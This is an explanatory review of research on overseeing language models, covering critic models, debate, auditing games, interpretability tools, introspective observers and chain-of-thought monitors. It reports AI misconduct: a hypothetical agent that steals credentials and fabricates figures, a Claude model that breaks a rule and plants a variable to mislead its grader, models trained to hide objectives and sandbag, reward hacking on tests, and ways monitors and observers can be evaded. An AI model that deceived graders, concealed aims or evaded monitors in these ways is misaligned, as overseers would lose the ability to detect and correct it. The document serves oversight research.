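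A pattern with high coverage accounts for many of the errors, and a pattern with a high error ratio is a good reason for suspicion. An error ratio of 0.5 means that one answer in three is wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, five skills reached that ratio for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and together covered 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one skill did, and it covered 11.2% of the errors. As a model improves, its remaining mistakes may be harder to summarise in a short list.

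In an earlier experiment in 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people such patterns, but this did not improve their accuracy when they answered questions with a language model's help. Stringham and colleagues suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may know that a model is unreliable on a question and still have no better answer. They reused the questions and lessons, but asked 20 people before and after the lesson whether they would use the AI for each question.

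Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail (p = 0.0009). The gain was larger for people without graduate training in computer science, but varied widely by topic. Accuracy in predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. People seem to have applied some of the lessons to questions where those lessons didn't fit.

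The experiment was small, and the researchers recruited doctoral students and their friends after a pilot in which only two of six online workers seemed to understand the task. Everyone saw the same 20 questions twice, and no group answered them twice without the lesson, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants also predicted failures without having to find a fault in a particular answer. A customer who knows that an agent often invents figures would still have to work out whether the figures in a given answer were invented.

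But for an overseer who can reject work without replacing it, predicting failure is closer to the job than getting the right answer. Misalignment may also need an error-ratio threshold lower than 0.5. If an agent steals a key in one of 50 runs where it can't open a source, the error ratio is only about 0.02, but an engineer would want to know. Stringham and colleagues also accept that lower ratios can matter when the stakes are high.

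### Model-written critiques

A second model can also read the first model's work and list possible errors, and a person then decides which ones are real. Checking a specific criticism usually takes less effort than searching for errors.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested this at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Paid programmers put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings. Because the bugs were planted, the raters knew of at least one real fault that a good critique should mention.

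CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Reviewers who worked from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than reviews by people without AI.

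A critic that makes more complaints tends to catch more real bugs but also to invent more false ones, much like an overseer who flags problems on weaker evidence. Teams of humans working with the critic improved on this trade-off, inventing fewer faults than the critic alone did at a similar level of thoroughness. They often deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own, so they may have missed many of the bugs that the critic missed.

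CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. When it flagged such an answer, a second reviewer who saw the critique marked the answer down substantially 24% of the time. Without critiques, second reviewers did so for 6% of the answers called flawless. This comparison may overstate how much the critiques helped reviewers, since the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged. Still, it suggests that a critic can direct second reviews to the answers that most need them.

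These results come from an early critic tested on short pieces of code. The more recent *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested an AI assistant that checked facts for human raters. Some ways of presenting the assistant's work helped raters most when its verdict was right but hurt them most when it was wrong, with no overall gain. Another format raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong (61.5% without help, 64.0% with it). The AI was not very confident in these cases.

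Overseers therefore also need to notice when the critic is wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) measured this with experts who reviewed an AI's evaluations of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct evaluations, with an AUROC of 0.77. They caught 55% of errors that moved a score by four points and 29% of those that moved it by two.

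A critique may also influence what people look for. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a test in which four people read the same AI-written critique of a research paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper and four people are very weak evidence, but it may be safer for a second reviewer not to see the same critique.

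### Showing both sides

Merely showing people an alternative answer seems to do little to help them catch errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's top two answers to questions where it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy improved when the suggestion was right, but not meaningfully when it was wrong.

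Arguments for each answer may help more. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 online participants difficult questions with two possible answers about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was usually right, and its initial answers were correct for three of the four questions each person saw. Everyone made a first guess and later questioned the AI freely. Half of them read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning it.

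People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest, which is not a significant improvement. The AI alone was right 75% of the time. But in a comparison the researchers had not planned, people who read both arguments did better than the rest when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001).

Reading both arguments seems to have made people less deferential to the AI rather than better at detecting its errors. They moved less towards the AI's answer, but this reduction was not significantly larger when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Their confidence also predicted their accuracy less well. Less deference could still help an engineer who must prevent credential theft.

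### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers over several rounds and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that if one debater lied, the other would be able to expose the lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

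A customer who reads an agent's account of its own work is much like a judge in consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that, in earlier experiments, human judges in consultancy made many errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent could draw attention to that evidence.

Two recent experiments measured people's accuracy before and after each procedure.

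| Experiment | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 participants judged factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o, with access to relevant sources, played the debaters and the consultant. Participants' final accuracy was about 10 points higher after debate than after consultancy (p < 0.01), and their confidence was a better guide to their accuracy.

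Much of debate's advantage came from people with mainstream views, who changed a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Among sceptics, final accuracy was 69.0% after debate and 64.3% after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. The 896 sessions came from 68 people, so the estimates are less certain than they would be if each session had come from a different person.

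The consultancy sessions also show that people often accept one-sided advice even when it is wrong. Combining the figures that Rahman and colleagues report gives an accuracy of about 84% when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. People therefore rejected 37% of wrong advice and 16% of right advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.67 and a c of 0.66. If people judged debates equally well whichever side was true, they would reject about 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, with a d′ of about 1.05 and a c of 0.

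So debate seems to improve detection as well as make people less inclined to accept an answer. But the comparison depends on a consultant that is wrong half the time. At the rates above, if the consultant were right more than about 70% of the time, people would be right more often with it than with a debate, though they would still accept most of its errors.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had each participant judge one case about a little-known scientific or technological development, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. Accuracy showed a statistically significant gain after debate (p = 0.028) and hardly changed after consultancy.

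That is weaker evidence for debate over consultancy than it may appear. The percentages correspond to 53 right answers out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy, a difference that chance could easily produce. The debate group also started below 50%, so some of its improvement may be regression to the mean. Still, the results of the two experiments were in the same direction, with different subjects and models.

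Two additions to debate look promising. Carro and colleagues combined several judges' votes, giving more weight to confident ones, and accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among judges added nothing. Confidence could also help decide which cases to review again. In a pooled sample of people who had read debates, judgements made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements.

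### When the judge knows less

Debate has worked best when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't. In earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Short debates without full access to the information did not help people answer hard reading questions. In other experiments, AI judges that had the same information as the debaters did not reliably do better with debate than by answering directly.

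Having information the judge lacks is not enough if the debaters can't use it. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also used AI judges and found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Among people, those who were less confident before a debate improved about four points more than the others, but the difference was not significant.

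The customer of the earnings agent fits these conditions fairly well. The customer can't see the log, but a second model could read it and quote the line that records the login with someone else's key. An engineer who has already read the log would gain less from this. Both would need a way to confirm that the quoted line is genuine.

### Could the more persuasive side win?

Debate relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. If that is false, the more skilful arguer could win regardless of the truth. This is worrying because, in the experiments on written reasons, lay readers had the most trouble with coherent arguments that left something out or rested on a false premise.

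One reply is that persuasive skill also helps the honest side. According to Carro and colleagues, making debaters more persuasive improved judges' accuracy in a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues. But Recchia and colleagues note that when the same experiment used consultancy, in which no opponent answers the consultant, stronger consultants led judges to agree with them more often and to be right less often.

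Another reply concerns what models would learn if developers rewarded them for winning. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) reports that the advantage of telling the truth grows as judges become more capable under debate, but not under consultancy. This is reassuring only if judges keep up with the debaters, and human judges don't improve with each new model. Elasky and colleagues cite work in which debate did better than the other oversight methods tested when the gap in ability was fixed, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

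Training models through debate has had mixed results so far. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which it reduced reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, and another in which debaters learned to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses. The human experiments don't settle which result would apply to human judges, because the debaters weren't trained to persuade those particular judges.

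Elasky and colleagues reduce one source of the problem by making the opponent a critic that checks an answer, so no model is assigned a falsehood to defend. But the critic must still report what it finds. If the earnings agent and its critic were copies of the same misaligned model, they might argue about the figures without telling the customer that the agent used a stolen key to access the data.

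## Which explanations help red-teamers and auditors find hidden behaviour?

Critiques and debates start from an answer that someone has to accept or reject, but auditors often have to decide what to look for before they have anything to judge. An auditor of the earnings agent, for example, may not know that its misbehaviour involves other people's keys, or that it misbehaves at all. Red-teamers, who provoke a system to find out how it can go wrong, face the same difficulty.

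Auditors can test their suspicions. If an explanation suggests that the agent takes credentials, an auditor can run the agent on fifty tasks with a credential within reach and count how often the agent uses it. Hints that are wrong nine times out of ten can still be useful if they are quick to test, although they would badly mislead a customer who believed them without testing. False hints mainly waste an auditor's time, but the audit may end before the auditor gets to the right idea.

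### Auditing games

Researchers can't score an audit of an ordinary model, because they have no complete list of its faults to compare with the auditor's findings. So they use auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

Some early tests of this kind used image classifiers. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 triggers in a classifier, each of which caused a particular wrong answer, and tested whether interpretability tools helped people identify them. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), crowdworkers in that test picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But because they chose from a list, they didn't have to think of the right possibility themselves,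 which is the hardest part of an audit.

A 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues became the pattern for later auditing games with language models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model in that experiment was trained. It first learned from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models (the programs that score a model's answers during training). Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but one was an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. An auditor who notices only that the model favours chocolate hasn't won, because winning requires discovering that it is exploiting known errors in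 reward models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in that experiment found the hidden objective. It also cites a game in which access to a model's inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, November 2026) found that human auditors reading research records had an AUROC of 0.59, not significantly above chance, while the best AI models reached about 0.73.

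Four teams are too few to show which tools helped the auditors succeed. Human audits are also slow, and people can't repeat one once they know the answer. Most of the newer experiments therefore use AI agents as auditors. Their results show how well a particular language model can use an explanation, but human auditors might do better or worse.

### Three ways to read activations

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of one). The activations contain much of what the model has computed so far, but people can't read them directly. Auditors have three main tools for translating them, and each produces a different kind of output.

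A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few "features" out of a very large set. Researchers or another model label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The auditor sees a list of labels, such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The auditor can tell from a label what the topic is but not what the model is doing with it, and can learn only about topics that have a feature.

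An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested one on 20 models that gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to say it. An auditor could ask the oracle for the word directly, and it answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%.

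These figures make the oracle look better than it would to an auditor with ordinary access to the model. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle still did worse than the best method that used only inputs and outputs, which was to have the model complete a user's message that began "The secret is...".

An auditor using an oracle also has to know what to ask, and the question itself may suggest a plausible answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of the question moved their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. The auditor could then get a correct answer but learn nothing they couldn't have learned by reading the text carefully.

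A natural-language autoencoder needs no question. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short written description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and the bars measure the distance between them. To see how much the description preserves, researchers compare this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

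share of variation recovered = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

The formula doesn't require the description to be true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the test checks whether a description contains enough to rebuild the activation, but doesn't penalise false additions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims at a substantial rate, and further training didn't reduce it. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle the text never mentioned.

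The researchers recommend trusting broad themes over details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens over claims that appear once. These rules held up when they compared descriptions with the text the model had read. Auditors care more about claims about what the model is inferring or planning, and there is no text to check those claims against.

More training doesn't reliably fix weak descriptions either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests that include catching a model that silently fabricates something, which is close to what the earnings agent did. Scores on all the tests rose early in training, but extended training lowered some of them. Bazzani and Mossing did improve results by using activations from several layers and positions, and they also reduced the number of false claims.

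Reading a description for every token of a long transcript would take far too long. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.7 million descriptions of transcripts involving concealment or prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the model will read. On three of four datasets, describing only 5% of the tokens produced a description that mentioned the threat nearly as often as describing all of them. An auditor would still have to notice that description and believe it.

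Anthropic has used natural-language autoencoders to audit models before release. In one example of natural misalignment from a training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it hadn't. The autoencoder's output described the variable as a way to mislead a grader. None of this reasoning appeared in the model's visible output, so an auditor who read only that output might have missed the motive.

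Researchers can't observe a model's motives directly, so they have to check interpretations of them indirectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for descriptions suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic, the measured suspicion fell or stayed level in every case, as it should if the measure tracks something real. The measure can also miss suspicion. In a scenario that tempted the model to commit blackmail, suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own text, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

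### What an AI investigator does with its tools

AuditBench compares tools on a wider range of hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it. All then went through one of two kinds of training to stop them from confessing.

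The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
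|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools are black-box, meaning they need no access to the model's internals. In text completion, the model continues text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes what a user might say next. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. The helper, or "scaffold", is a second model that writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results.

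These tools give auditors more behaviour to examine, but none of them explains why a model acted as it did. The behaviour is often something the model had learned not to show in conversation. One model, whose fictitious developer was a rival of Anthropic, gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else.

All 56 models played a system made by an invented company, Nexus Research. When the agent had the model write users' messages, many of these users claimed to work at Anthropic. That led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that read the model's internals helped the agent find this behaviour.

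Those tools did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In one version of that model, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But prefilling and text completion with a helper each reached 15.

The results depended heavily on how the model had learned its hidden behaviour. Text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents, perhaps because continuing a document resembles how those models learned the behaviour. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. A model that became misaligned in normal training might resemble either group, or neither.

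AuditBench also counts only correct guesses. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, so it can't measure how often auditors raise false alarms about models without one. An auditor with one right guess and nine wrong ones would still need to work out which was right, and an auditor of a harmless model might make ten guesses that are all wrong.

### Why accurate evidence went unused

Some of the tools gave accurate evidence that didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

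The agent underused its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often made the model begin with words the model would probably have used anyway, which revealed nothing new. The helper models improved results largely by doing this work for the agent.

Tools could also distract the agent. Agents that read summaries of automated test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Steering a model towards honesty made it confess to misalignment it didn't have, and the agent spent time investigating the false confessions.

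Finally, the agent often failed to infer the right hypothesis from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder's label about programming formats, quoted above, was a useful clue, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model became much more enthusiastic as conversations went on. A summary described this directly, but the agent mistook the behaviour for flattery.

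Guo and colleagues measured a similar gap in a simpler, simulated audit. They trained two small models on a collection of online comments, one with the toxic comments and one without. The auditor had to identify the model from an input and the one to five most important sparse-autoencoder features. For an ideal reader, the useful information rose up to three features and then levelled off. Three features came within about 4% of the full value available.

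A language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for the human auditor. One or two features did not improve its accuracy, three improved it by 2 percentage points, four by 3 and five by 4. An ideal reader would have learned almost nothing new from the extra features, but they still helped the model, perhaps because repetition made the pattern easier to see. Even with five features, the model used only a small part of the information available. Unlike a real auditor, it was given the right question and two possible answers at the start.

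Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got better results with natural-language autoencoders, using the model from Marks and colleagues' game and an AI auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. AI auditors in earlier work had depended on access to the model's training data, but some succeeded without it when they used natural-language autoencoders. The auditor typically got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations, which labelled the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual biases but did not reliably help the auditor find what connected them.

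This success depended on several choices. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer of the model never mentioned reward models, so an auditor who picked that layer would have missed the root cause. The researchers also changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which is reasonable but favours tools of this kind. The benefit also depended on what else the auditor could search. When it had only the early training documents, which included those about the fictitious Oxford study, searching alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing. When it had all the training data, it mostly searched the later material, and the descriptions raised its success rate.

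### Explaining behaviour by editing the prompt

An auditor can investigate why a model did something by changing part of the prompt and checking whether the model does it again. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this with a method called CHIVE and used it on behaviour that nobody had planted.

CHIVE collects 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge then checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation. Each investigation costs about one to two dollars.

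In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a computer program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

The random number is at least 0 and less than 1, and "floor" rounds down. So for randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses contained this kind of mistake.

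The investigator suspected that the parameter names caused the mistake, because "max" sounds like an upper limit. It renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and left the rest of the program unchanged. The mistake then appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. These experiments support the explanation that Gemma relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic, and an auditor can check that explanation.

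This was an ordinary mistake, but auditors can use the same method to investigate more worrying behaviour. In another case, a model invented a file name to use a tool because its instructions told it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. An auditor could similarly check whether the earnings agent still takes keys when the filings are easy to open, or when its instructions allow it to report that it found nothing.

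Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read activations could help an AI predict the results of such experiments. The AI saw a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. It could consult one of the three tools up to five times. The table shows the AUROC for 1,294 predictions about Gemma.

| AI predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
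|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool gave any predictor better results than the transcript did. Two of the tools misled Gemini, which did significantly worse with them, but they left the other two predictors' performance roughly unchanged. Allowing more consultations didn't help Opus, and neither did an overnight search for better instructions.

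The tools did affect Opus's answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, it said more often that an edit to the prompt would make no difference. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% when the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% when it didn't. Treating "this edit matters" as the positive response, sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, from about 1.26 to 1.21, while the response criterion (c) rose from 0.02 to 0.27. The autoencoder's descriptions mainly raised the amount of evidence Opus needed before it said an edit mattered.

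One error shows how this could happen. A user asked what goals streamers set on the video platform Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. xqc is a famous streamer, and the descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned many famous streamers. With these descriptions, Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without them, it had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

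The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement that one caused the other in only three of the 479 cases where an edit changed the behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar objection in its title.

Supporters could reply that these tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which an auditor then tests by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them this way when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

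Karvonen and colleagues doubt that an auditor needs the tool even for this. They described four of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases to two older Claude models without revealing the causes. In every case, each model included the right cause in its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This is a good reason to ask a language model for ideas before setting up a more expensive tool. The result may overstate how easy the causes were to guess, though, because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers.

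### Planted and natural behaviour

Tools that read activations have done well in several auditing games but not in this test of natural behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviour is easier to spot because it leaves something in the activations that doesn't fit the conversation. If a model's activations represent the word "gold" when nothing in the conversation concerns gold, an auditor can guess that gold is the secret. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter name, so a description that mentions it doesn't stand out from descriptions of anything else the model has read.

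This is plausible, but the two kinds of experiment also involve different tasks. In a game, the auditor has to find a model's hidden behaviour. In the CHIVE test, the predictor already knows the behaviour and a possible cause, and has to judge whether the cause is real. A tool could work well for the first task and poorly for the second, whether the behaviour was planted or natural. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking auditors to find unknown natural behaviours, or to predict how edits to a prompt would affect planted ones.

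CHIVE also covers only some natural behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues kept cases in which a clear change to the prompt had a large effect, and most of these were oddities or mistakes rather than misalignment. A model with a concealed aim might act on it across many prompts, and then no single edit would remove the behaviour. Activation-reading tools could do better or worse in such cases, and if they did worse, the auditor would be less likely to notice.

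Rare behaviour is hard to study by editing prompts. CHIVE investigates only behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of responses. If the earnings agent took a key in one of every 50 runs, a batch of 30 runs would contain no theft about 55% of the time. An auditor would need hundreds of runs to measure whether an edit made theft less common. Each agent run also costs far more than a short answer about a computer program.

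### Asking the model about itself

The simplest way to find out why a model did something is to ask it, but ordinary training does little to reward accurate answers. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an attempt to change this by giving Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, which answers questions about the model's behaviour in its usual role as an assistant. Training rewarded the observer for answers that matched what the assistant actually did.

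For some training questions, the observer had to predict what the assistant would do next. For others, the researchers secretly told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to recognise the trait from the response. They then tested the observer on misbehaviour it had not trained on, including cheating on programming tasks, changing an ethical judgement to please the user, and falsely claiming to have run code.

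| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be honest | 0.864 |
| A different model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

In one example, the assistant falsely said it had run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The observer correctly reported that the assistant had not run it. An auditor could ask the earnings agent the same sort of question about the figures it invented.

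The researchers believe the observer does well partly because it shares the assistant's internal computations. Two larger models trained on the same questions and answers scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But both did much worse than the outside model that simply read the transcript, so their training may have gone badly. In a closer comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained two models of similar size to predict their own and each other's responses to edited prompts, and neither was better at predicting itself. It is therefore still uncertain whether a model has useful private knowledge of its own behaviour, but an auditor could benefit from an accurate observer either way.

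Accurate yes-or-no answers don't guarantee good explanations. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the effect of editing the prompt. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. Their claims were confident and specific but often wrong, so a strong predictor that believed them gave up a better guess of its own.

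The observer's results come from a single model, and the test of cheating on programming tasks had only 40 cases. The researchers did not test the observer on models with planted hidden objectives, so its results cannot be compared directly with those of the tools in AuditBench. They also warn that, because the assistant and the observer are parts of the same model, misalignment in the assistant could spread to the observer, and training the assistant using the observer's reports could teach it to evade the observer. They therefore advise developers against such training. If the earnings agent had learned to hide its use of stolen keys, a denial from its observer would be weak evidence until an auditor had checked the login records.

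## What do automated monitors gain from a model's written reasoning?

A model writes its chain of thought to get its work done, whereas a trained observer composes answers for the auditor asking the questions. If the earnings agent has to plan a way around a filing that won't open, the plan may therefore appear in its chain of thought even if no one asks about it.

People can't read all the text that thousands of agents produce, so developers use other models to monitor them. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes such monitors as the main oversight of the agents that AI developers run internally. Developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

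### What a monitor reads

A monitoring model works from a record of what the agent did. The actions are the agent's commands and their results, such as a web page or an error message. The reasoning is the text the agent writes between actions to work out what to do next. A developer can show the monitor the actions, the reasoning or both, and ask it for a suspicion score, for example from 0 for honest work to 1 for clear misconduct.

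The developer also has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, scored a batch of honest work and set the threshold to flag about 5% of it. The actual rate for their main monitor was 8.4% because its scores came in coarse steps.

Suppose a monitor sees only the earnings agent's actions. The agent searches a public code repository, copies a string of characters from it, and uses that string to log in. This looks bad, but the firm may carelessly store its own keys there. A monitor that also sees the reasoning might read "this key isn't ours, but it works", which rules out that explanation. A monitor that sees only the reasoning would know what the agent intended but not whether the login succeeded.

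The invented figures are harder to catch from actions alone. The agent can make up a number without running a command, so an action-only monitor would have to detect that none of the pages the agent opened contained the figures in its table.

A model's written reasoning helps an automated monitor only if the monitor is running. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) recount the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been on.

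### Incomplete reasoning can still reveal the problem

Written reasoning can help a monitor even if it isn't faithful, that is, even if it doesn't report what drove the model's behaviour. Suppose the agent writes only this before it logs in: "Filing won't load. Someone's key is in this repository. Try it." The note is a badly incomplete account of the model's behaviour, because it doesn't explain why the agent preferred a stranger's key to admitting failure. The computation that produced that preference may never have appeared in words. The note is still excellent evidence for a monitor, because it shows that the agent intends to use someone else's key.

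Reasoning can be unfaithful in ways that matter more. Davies and Bearman describe models that settle on an answer before writing a plausible justification. In other cases, the model needs the extra computation that comes with writing, but the words don't describe that computation. Either case could mislead a monitor, though a justification written afterwards may still mention the key.

Conversely, a monitor can have everything it needs and still reach the wrong verdict. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models analyse computer code for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models then labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect, using the code, the model's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer.

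For one of the models, the jury's labels matched human labels on 42% of the analyses. Labeling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. Across all three models, the jury labeled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses "incorrect".

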